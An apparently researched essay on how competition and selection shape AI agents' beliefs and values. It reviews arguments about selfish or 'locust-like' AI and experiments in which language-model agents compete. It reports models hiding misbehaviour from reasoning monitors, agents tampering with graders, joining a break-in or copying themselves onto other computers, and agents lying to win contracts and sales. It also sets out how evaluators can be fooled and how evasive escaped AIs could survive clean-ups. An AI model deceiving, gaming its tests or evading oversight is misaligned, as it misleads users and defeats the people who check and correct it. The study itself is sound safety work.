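The proof works because both players want the same thing, a line of three. Agents with different final goals are in the same position only until they start to spend resources on those goals. After that, the result depends on how they spend. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same returns of 2% a period, and one of them spends nothing on its goal:

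| What the other agent spends on its goal | Its wealth after 500 periods, compared with the agent that spends nothing |
|---|---|
| Nothing until after period 500 | 100% |
| 10% of its wealth, once | 90% |
| A fixed amount each period, equal to 1% of its starting wealth | 49% |
| 1% of its current wealth each period | 0.7% |

In the last row, the agent keeps 99% of its wealth each period, and over 500 periods that compounds to 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. The same compounding makes patience valuable in the survival index for traders. Giving up a fixed amount each period does much less harm because it becomes a shrinking share of a growing fortune.

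An agent that wants to use its resources well can therefore keep up with its competitors by delaying spending, but it eventually has to spend. If the competition never ends and the agent never spends, it will do no more good than an agent that only wants to hoard.

Critics of the assumption also point out that an AI which respects its user's wishes may repeat the user's mistakes. If the user vetoes a plan because it is too complicated to understand, the AI can't use it, even if a rival does. Defenders reply that users don't need to understand every plan, because they can ask the AI to gain influence for them and to make sure they stay in control of it.

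### Can goodness compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed these problems in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He expects AI to outperform biological humans at almost every kind of work, but he does not conclude that human values must lose. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents direct it according to their values, and the children are what they value. The parents could replace the guard with a machine without changing their values or their children. Similarly, highly competitive AIs could do all the work for people who no longer work.

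The comparison also helps separate two disadvantages good values might have. One is the difficulty of making an AI pursue the intended goal, which better alignment methods could reduce. The other comes from the goal itself, since an AI that faithfully serves someone who refuses to lie won't lie either, even when lying would help it win.

Carlsmith also distinguishes failures of strategy stealing from races that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. The economist Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) describes a similar race, in which colonists use up the resources of space to spread faster. If two fleets each burn 40% of what they find and still arrive together, each is left with 60%. Both would have gained from an agreement to go more slowly, though such agreements may be hard to enforce.

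Carlsmith's main example of a failure of strategy stealing is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume for its own sake. If burning an entire galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% faster, an agent that wants paperclips would still refuse, because it needs the galaxy to make them. An agent that wants people to flourish would refuse too, but a locust would burn the galaxy and move on. The others can't make a deal with the locust to prevent this, because it wants to burn galaxies.

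How much the locust gains depends on the contest. If it spreads 1% faster into empty space, it fills a region only about 3% larger in the same time. If everyone is heading for the same galaxies, the same advantage could let it reach all of them first. It could also attack agents that have already settled. One commenter on the talk put the chance at about 80% that whoever reached a place in space first could defend it with few resources, in which case a locust could not take much from its neighbours. Carlsmith is less sure, and doubts anyone knows enough about war in space to be confident.

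Ordinary moral values could also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that won't lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying or stealing. This is a serious problem if rivals can cheat in secret, but a reputation for honesty can also attract partners, as it does in Millidge's case for cooperation. The disadvantage is harder to avoid if the winning strategy itself causes terrible suffering, because an agent that wants to prevent suffering can't follow that strategy without causing it.

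An agent that cares about vulnerable beings has to protect them, and its enemies can threaten them to extort the agent. The resources needed for protection alone may be manageable. Keeping a fixed number of humans safe and fed is like the third row of the table, while giving them 1% of everything forever is like the last. But even a rival with only twice the agent's wealth could be dangerous if it could use that advantage to win a war.

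Persuasion could also favour some values if they are easier to spread than others. Agents that never stop to think may grab resources while more careful ones are still deciding what to do. Some of these hasty agents may be making a mistake even by their own standards. For example, an agent might cause suffering on its way to power that it would have regretted on reflection.

Carlsmith accepts that his standard is very high, because strategy stealing fails if any possible set of values has an advantage over good ones. A possible rival does no harm unless someone creates it. An agent with terrible aims may also have weaknesses, such as a refusal to lie or something fragile to protect. Competitiveness has no single scale, since it depends on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

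### Limiting the competition

If coordination with a locust is impossible, the obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating one or to stop it from growing. Carlsmith discusses bans on creating such agents and limits on reproduction, military power, technological progress and the settlement of space.

These remedies could be as dangerous as the problem. An authority strong enough to enforce them everywhere could become a tyranny, or it could prevent learning and change for fear of where they might lead. Carlsmith compares it to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The authority would also need extraordinary foresight, because selection acts within organisations as well as between them. For example, a department that values its budget as an end in itself may outgrow one that cares about the organisation's purpose.

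So it matters how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith points out that successful locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit intelligent rivals, so they would probably be highly intelligent. They might also be conscious, unlike the grey mass of machines many people imagine, because it's possible that any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, though nobody knows whether that is true. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least for agents like these, despite the risks.

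### Will values stop evolving?

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined minds that could copy and redesign themselves, and feared that those that still valued humour, love or play would lose to those that had removed everything except work. The winners might not even be conscious. He argued that only a "singleton", a single authority with no serious rivals, could keep evolution under control.

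Hanson also expects competition to keep shaping what agents want, but he is less alarmed by it. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of computer copies of human brains, describes employers who keep copying the most productive minds until wages fall close to the cost of running a copy. He has also argued that in the long run selection will favour agents that want descendants for their own sake.

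The alternative is that once agents can fix the values of their successors, competition will stop shaping those values, and the two will "decouple". People who expect this argue that a capable agent can tell when pursuing its values now would weaken it later, so it will copy the best strategy first and pursue its values afterwards. They also argue that a computer program can copy itself exactly, whereas humans die and raise children who disagree with them. Finally, they argue that a successor with different goals might turn on its maker, so checking its goals would be worthwhile even if that took a lot of resources.

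Others doubt that checking a successor's goals will ever be easy enough. An exact copy is no smarter than the original, so an agent that wants a better successor has to design something new. Today's neural networks don't store their goals separately, so the goals can't simply be moved to a new design. An agent with the goal of making paperclips might be unable to tell which of its billions of parameters produce that goal. Each more capable generation may also be harder to check than the last. Agents that don't care about their successors' goals can skip the checks and expand faster. Similarly, some of history's most influential countries expanded by founding colonies that later broke away.

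Both sides could accept this calculation. Suppose one lineage of AIs spends 1% of its wealth in each generation on checks to ensure that its successors share its goal. After 500 generations it still has that goal, but only 0.7% of the wealth it would have had without the checks. A second lineage spends nothing on checks, and each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the goal. After 500 generations it has about 150 times as much wealth as the first, but only a 0.7% chance of still having its original goal.

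On average, the two approaches leave equal resources for the original goal. An agent that cares only about that goal should run the checks if the share of its wealth they use is smaller than the chance of losing the goal without them. But competition favours the second lineage either way, because it selects for wealth regardless of what the wealth is for. If many lineages follow the second approach, most of the wealth will end up serving goals that none of their founders had.

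The number of generations matters a lot. After five generations instead of 500, the first lineage would still have 95% of its potential wealth, and the second would have a 95% chance of keeping its goal. Some people who expect values to become fixed think a few generations will be enough, because AIs will soon understand minds well enough to check their successors using almost no resources. Nobody has shown that this is possible when the successor is more capable than the AI checking it. Even if they are right, the values that become fixed will be those of the agents around at the time, and earlier competition may already have shaped those values.

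Selection would continue even if agents copied their values perfectly, because heredity is one of Lewontin's conditions for evolution and copying makes it more reliable. If locusts grow faster than other agents and always produce more locusts, their share will rise even though no agent's values change. Competition would have no effect on which values spread only if agents could fix their values and agents with different values grew at the same rate, or if some authority or secure border stopped the faster ones from taking over.

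### Goals that can wait

Whether a final value is a disadvantage often depends on when the agent has to act on it. Wanting to count the sand on Boracay at some point is close to neutral if the beach will still be there in a thousand years, because the agent can get rich first. Wanting it counted every year is a disadvantage, because the agent has to keep spending on the count. Similarly, a kind agent that wants as little suffering as possible over the whole future can save now and help more people later, while one that can't bear to leave anyone hungry today has to spend today, and will have less tomorrow than a rival that doesn't care.

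Waiting helps the agent only if it will still want the same thing later and can protect its resources until then. If it expects its values to change or a rival to take its resources, it may do better to use them early and accept that it will fall behind.

An agent that values growth for its own sake does not always have an advantage, because an agent gathering resources for another goal can grow just as fast. The first agent grows faster when the second starts using its resources for that goal, or when the fastest way to grow would destroy what the second agent wants.

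## What kind of selection acts on AI systems?

An AI that values growth for its own sake can outgrow its rivals only if something copies it. At present, people do most of the copying, and they can refuse to copy such a system. If AIs could copy themselves and pay for their own computing power, that refusal would not stop them. The effect of competition on AIs' beliefs and values therefore depends on who or what decides which systems continue.

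### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make the most influential AIs selfish. His argument has four steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AIs differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and some AIs spread more than others.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can return favours.
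3. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold between humans and AIs that far surpass them.
4. The AIs that spread most will therefore tend to be selfish towards humans.

The first step is hard to dispute, but it shows only that selection occurs, not what it favours. To support the second, Hendrycks gives the example of lions. A male that kills cubs fathered by other males has more cubs of his own, so kindness to all cubs does not spread. He expects something similar among AIs that work for companies. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it should do better.

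Whether an AI that is willing to break the law does better than a law-abiding rival depends partly on its beliefs. Suppose a crime would add 5 to a company's profit, but discovery would bring a loss of 100. The crime pays on average only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. An AI that can estimate this chance accurately will break the law only when it pays, and so will earn at least as much on average as the law-abiding rival. An AI that thinks the chance is 1% when it is really 10% will lose an average of 5 per crime. Even an AI with accurate estimates loses its advantage if customers can tell that it is willing to break the law and refuse to use it.

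In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Tao argue that selfishness is not the source of the danger. The word "selfish" is ambiguous. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI and Evolution* points out that a parent may care about a child for the child's own sake, although this care also spreads the parent's genes. Similarly, an AI that really cared about its users might spread because they liked it. An AI with no interest in its own survival could also do great harm on behalf of a cruel owner.

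### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that his argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. His claim that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions uses a broad sense that includes dog breeding, but his claim that selection favours selfishness is about blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce, so a process can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still favour docility.

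Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical Darwinian evolution, small random changes pass from parent to child. AI developers make large, planned changes, borrow ideas from rivals, and decide which systems to release.

They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe. An army could breed AIs to be lethal, as some people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger. But they think deliberate self-improvement would be different, because an AI would then be the breeder, choosing its successors with foresight, and the result would depend on what it wanted.

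### The exchange of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They separate "breeder" selection, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" selection, which arises in an open environment that nobody directs. One such environment is Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and parasites of parasites have evolved there.

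Maarten Boudry replied in July in a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, and made his case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* All four writers agree that ecosystem selection would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether breeding is reassuring.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't make the animals harder to control, while developers breed AIs for intelligence, which may make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have grown far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can act only on a chessboard, so they are weak evidence about AIs that can write software and talk to people.

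The three also point out that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at hacking. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for their own purposes. He thinks such varied aims make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. This is a good reply to the claim that every lineage will end up the same, but one dangerous lineage could do serious harm.

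Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way and knew nothing about genes until recently. But AI operates on a much larger scale than dogs do. A model that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without such a failure. If its copies then do ten million tasks a day, they will fail disastrously about 100 times a day.

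The two sides are closer on policy. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but objects to the other side's appeal to the precautionary principle because bans can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil fuel pollution.

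### Who decides today?

People still have considerable influence over which AI systems spread, as Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. But AIs now do much of the work of producing and comparing variants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the successful versions become the parents of later ones. Müller and colleagues think such methods make AI more like an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because the agents succeed or fail mainly on programming tests that people chose.

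AIs can also run searches so large that people would find them hard to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared their findings, built on the promising ones and reached a solution in about 88 hours (Lo and Zhao, 2026, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*). People chose the problem, but the agents did much of the selection among ideas.

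Müller and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. In one, the systems did so without explicit instructions, and in the other, they broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve. An escaped copy would start an evolving lineage only if it could keep finding computing power and its copies differed in ways they passed on.

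Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to check for such a lineage by asking five questions about an AI and the tools around it:

- Can it create new copies without human help?
- Do changes to its instructions, memory or code persist in later copies?
- Can it produce new variants?
- Does something reward some variants more than others?
- Can it act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account?

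An agent that rewrites itself inside a sealed test environment may have every property except the last. Its developers can still delete it, so it is under breeder selection. If it could rent its own servers, the selection acting on it would be much closer to that in an ecosystem.

### What breeders can see

Breeders favour accurate beliefs when they can check the answers. For example, whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When breeders can't check, they reward what they think is right. Suppose a company's testers are right about 80% of questions and wrong about the rest. A model that always tells the truth scores 80%, while one that always gives the answer the testers believe scores 100%. The second model may also have accurate beliefs about the questions, but the test rewards accurate beliefs about the testers. Similarly, the program that beat KataGo depended more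 on information about KataGo than on information about Go.

Values are even harder to check. Lo and Zhao find that punishing selfish AIs favours real compliance only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. One way this can happen is that tests sometimes flag a helpful system by mistake. Suppose that, before penalties, an openly selfish system gains 10, a helpful one 8, and a selfish one that works at looking helpful 7. The test flags 80% of the openly selfish systems and 20% of the helpful ones, but only 10% of the fakers, because they have adapted to the test. The average results depend on the penalty for each flag:

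| Penalty | Openly selfish | Helpful | Selfish but looks helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 15 | −2 | 5 | 5.5 |

Helpful systems do best only if the penalty is between about 3.3 and 10. A better test would widen this range. If the test flagged helpful systems no more often than fakers, even the strongest penalty would not favour faking.

Real systems have already learned to beat tests. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and around 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

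Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI could pretend to be docile, and reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish. Their reply is fair if the deception is deliberate, but selection can also favour systems that look better than they are when none of them plans to deceive. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can do this. In computer simulations by Eicher (2026), deceptive beliefs could take over a population even when test scores correlated at 0.8 with a model's true value. Deception fell significantly only when better evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation were combined.

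Boudry also argues that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, so deception is a disadvantage. This is true only of deception the companies notice. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly argues that training on human rewards leads to good conduct only to the extent that "the selection environment actually rewards appropriate conduct".

If a test selects for the wrong thing, searching faster does not fix it. In Lo and Zhao's second paper, one of two events happens in each period, and only the systems that prepared for it leave copies. If event A happens 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 70% of its systems prepare for A. Any other share slows its growth by the relative entropy between how often the events happen and the shares of systems that prepare for them, as with bets in the market. But here the relative entropy depends on what the systems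 do, which might not reflect what they believe.

Suppose half the systems prepare for A at first, so the lineage loses 0.082 of growth per period. A faulty test then rewards them as if the right share were 90%. As the share preparing for A rises to 90%, the loss measured by the test falls from 0.368 to zero, while the real loss rises to 0.154. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants only brings such systems to the wrong behaviour faster. Selection by real results can eventually correct the population, but it may be slow.

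### What persists without a breeder

In an ecosystem, an AI's survival depends directly on its behaviour, with no intervening test. Selection would favour accurate beliefs about whatever affects copying, such as which computers are easy to enter and how people detect intruders. It would put little pressure on beliefs about anything else. It would also favour any values that lead to more copies, whether an AI values having descendants or only finishing a task that requires many servers.

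Attempts to remove such AIs would add another kind of selection. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Suppose each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary escaped AIs but only half of a rare kind that hides well. If the hiders start as 0.1% of the population, they make up about 5% after one clean-up, 71% after two and 99% after three. Only about one in 8,000 of the original AIs is left by then, but because they are software, the survivors could multiply quickly.

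Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without either side winning permanently, and people could use well-behaved AIs to hunt escaped ones. This comparison is less reassuring if escaped AIs can improve their own abilities, which ordinary viruses can't. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs keep much of the friendliness their ancestors' breeders selected. Escaped AIs would likewise start with the traits their developers gave them, but selection could gradually remove any that slowed copying.

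### AIs that still need people

An AI that can copy itself but needs people when something goes wrong falls between the two regimes. Lo and Zhao show how selection could favour helpful behaviour here, even though helping takes resources an AI could use to copy itself. Copies of the same model share software and hardware, so one fault can stop them all. If people then restore mainly the systems that helped them, helping makes a system more likely to continue after a fault.

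For example, suppose that in a normal period each system that helps people leaves 1.2 copies on average, and each one that doesn't leaves 1.5. One period in ten, a fault shuts down the whole lineage, and people restore every system that was helping. The table shows the size of the lineage after nine normal periods and one fault, if it starts at 1 and the same share of its systems helps in every period:

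| Share that helps people | None of the others come back | Half of the others come back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 19.2 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 15.1 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| 75% | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If people restore only helpful systems, the lineage does best when half of its systems help. If more than about 36% of the systems that don't help also come back, the lineage does best when none help. This is true whether people mistake those systems for helpful ones or the systems restore themselves.

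The insurance can also lose its value over time. A growing AI population may need more restoration than people can provide. Judging which systems deserve restoration takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits of helpful AIs, so each person has a reason to leave the judging to others. Even if selection continues to favour some help from AIs, it may be too little for humans to survive. But if AIs can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so their power to do harm shrinks too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AIs that depend on people in this way can't drive humans to extinction.

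## What happens when language-model agents compete?

Researchers have begun to study competition between AI systems by having language-model agents compete in simulated markets, auctions and games. Each agent is a language model with a system prompt, the standing instructions it is given before each task. Competition can change the agents' prompts or their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or it can remove some agents without changing the rest. A population that becomes less accurate or less honest may therefore have new beliefs, new values or just new habits.

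### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a population that meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution. The twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. A typical problem was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

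An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, after asking the model to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". They ran ten simulations in each of three conditions:

- In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
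- In the neutral condition, there was no money. Two agents chosen at random disappeared each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents took their places.

| Condition | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Tokens per answer in first round | Tokens per answer in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
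| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection pressure was about equally strong in both markets at first. The average agent lost 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 per round in the accuracy market and 309 − 100 = 209 in the token market, so it would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory or feedback, so they could not plan for the market they were in. Their prompts changed because some agents survived and others went bankrupt. By the end, prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market.

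The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they may still be real. A model that rewrites prompts may tend to add advice to work carefully even when nothing rewards it. If so, rewriting alone could explain about half of the rise in the accuracy market (29 of the 57 percentage points). Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, where accuracy fell even though rewriting seemed, if anything, to raise it. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

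### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although nobody rewarded wrong answers. Biologists would call accuracy and token use correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. If large hens lay large eggs, a farmer who breeds from the largest hens will get larger eggs without selecting for egg size. Language models do long multiplication by writing out the steps, so an agent that writes less usually gets fewer answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than the market.

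Correlated traits make it harder to tell which ones competition leaves open. Accuracy had no effect on an agent's balance in the token market, so it looks neutral, yet competition nearly eliminated accuracy. A value that doesn't affect success could change in the same way if it shares a cause with a trait that does. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in many unrelated situations.

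The token market changed how agents answered, but it did not make the underlying model any worse at arithmetic. With the original prompt, the model should get about 37% right again. It is less clear what the agents in the final round believed about their own answers. Someone who has to multiply five-digit numbers at a glance can give an answer while knowing it is probably wrong. Researchers could ask each agent for the probability that its answer is right. If agents that are right 10% of the time say 10%, the market has changed only their behaviour, but if they say 90%, they also have false beliefs about their answers.

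The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted with one another. Few customers would keep paying for a calculator that is right one time in ten if they could check its answers. A market could charge for both errors and tokens. The final agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. In a market that charged for both, the agents from the accuracy market would do better whenever the fine for a wrong answer was more than the price of about 340 tokens.

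### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves instead of their prompts. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played each audience member using a different character description.

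El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages. The table shows the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win half its contests against a copy of itself. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

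| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | Messages with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

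False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where false claims nearly tripled, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

El and Zou's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods, so pairing them makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the 14% rise came from text feedback. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. On average, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more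 common, by 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change.

The gains in persuasion carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But this does not show that the false claims persuaded them. The trained model might write livelier descriptions that also happen to contain more false details. Researchers could test this by removing the false claims from the winning descriptions and checking whether they still win.

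The experiment also doesn't show whether the models' beliefs or values changed. After training, one model described a watch case as silicone, although the product information didn't mention the material. The model may have learned that buyers like specific details, which would be an accurate belief about buyers. It may instead have come to care more about sales than about truth, or picked up a habit of adding details. If it could still report that the material was unknown when it had nothing to sell, it would still have an accurate belief about the case. If it also made things up when that didn't help it win, a habit would be more likely than a new goal.

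### Bidders that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent knows its own true abilities, costs and timetable, but the client sees only what the agents say. GPT-4o plays the client, then audits each session with access to the truth. An agent can then review the session, draw a lesson and rewrite its own instructions.

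The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, before and after one such revision:

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with at least one lie | Turns containing a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
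| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |

The agents won more often and lied more after the revision. But they had lied in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, so the revision strengthened an existing tendency.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy" in this setting, but their experiment cannot show this. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few agents with a different strategy can't do better. Testing this would require a population of deceivers, some honest newcomers and enough rounds to see which group grew. In their experiment, each agent revised its instructions once, and none multiplied or died out. GPT-4o also played every client, so the results may depend on how readily it accepts what it is told. A client that checked references or kept track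 of broken promises might favour honest bidders.

Ying and colleagues also argue that deception works in more situations than honesty. When they guided agents towards deception in one scenario and then tested them in nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won every contract. After guidance towards honesty, Qwen won 67%. But the agents guided towards honesty still lied in about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after an unguided revision. The experiment therefore compared different amounts and styles of lying, so it cannot show how a truthful bidder would do.

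It does offer some evidence about beliefs. When asked to assess their own conduct, agents given no guidance, or guided towards honesty, recognised every deception the auditor had found, so they seem to have known the truth when they said something else. When guided towards deception, Gemini recognised only 67% of its deceptions and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a kind of self-deception, like the kind Trivers proposed in humans, but the agents may also have classed their lies as fair tactics or refused to admit them. A better test would be to give an agent the contract and ask it to plan the work. If it claimed to have ten engineers but made a schedule for the three it had, its beliefs would still be accurate.

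### Making lies expensive

Deception works in these experiments partly because nobody punishes it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for use in an online marketplace where language-model agents write the product listings. Even when told to be honest, agents under competitive pressure invented product features in 63–80% of listings, depending on the model.

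The marketplace in the simulation can't check the listings against the truth. It sees only complaints, and some satisfied customers complain by mistake. If it lowered a seller's rating after every complaint, honest sellers would suffer too. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints below a threshold and use this formula for the rest:

loss of reputation = base penalty × (1 + 3.6 × current reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

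Reputation runs from 0 to 1. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% loses nothing. At a complaint rate of 20%, a seller with a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.215 times the base penalty, and one with a reputation of 0.8 loses 0.485 times the base penalty. The formula penalizes highly rated sellers more because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice or report a lie.

A penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent connects the penalty with what it did. Whenever an agent's rating fell, Yang and colleagues added a note to its instructions, reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them. They compared these agents with others whose ratings stayed high however much they lied. In all four models, agents lied freely when lying had no consequences and much less when it reduced their sales. A different note at the same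 moments did not have the same effect, so the extra pause for reflection can't explain the change.

These agents probably learned that lying would reduce their sales, rather than coming to value honesty for its own sake. The comparison group is good evidence for this, because an agent that valued honesty would also tell the truth when lying carried no penalty. The penalty can still protect customers, but only while the marketplace keeps applying it and the agents can't find lies that customers fail to notice.

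### Cooperation without concern for others

Competition can also make agents more cooperative. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which each agent received 10 units of a resource and was paired with another at random. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Everyone therefore gains if agents reward generous partners, but each agent saves units by giving nothing. After each generation, the best-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies with advice from the survivors.

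Under the same selection rules, cooperation grew over ten generations among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so these changes could partly reflect how each model rewrites advice. All three models are also old now.

Every agent was told that its goal was to maximise its own units and that only the best half would survive. Giving more was compatible with that selfish goal. The agents may have learned that generosity brings rewards, or the survivors may have passed on advice that worked. Giving in the last round, when nobody could reward it any more, would be better evidence of concern for others.

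But a model may give out of habit even when giving isn't rewarded. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. So paying is better for the group only when p is above 0.5.

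Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk, although the money then helped nobody, so neither selfishness nor concern for the group can explain these payments. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which choice would earn more at each level of risk, but these stated beliefs hardly affected how much they paid. When the researchers told the models that only their own earnings mattered, most paid less at zero risk, so their payments depended partly on how they interpreted the task.

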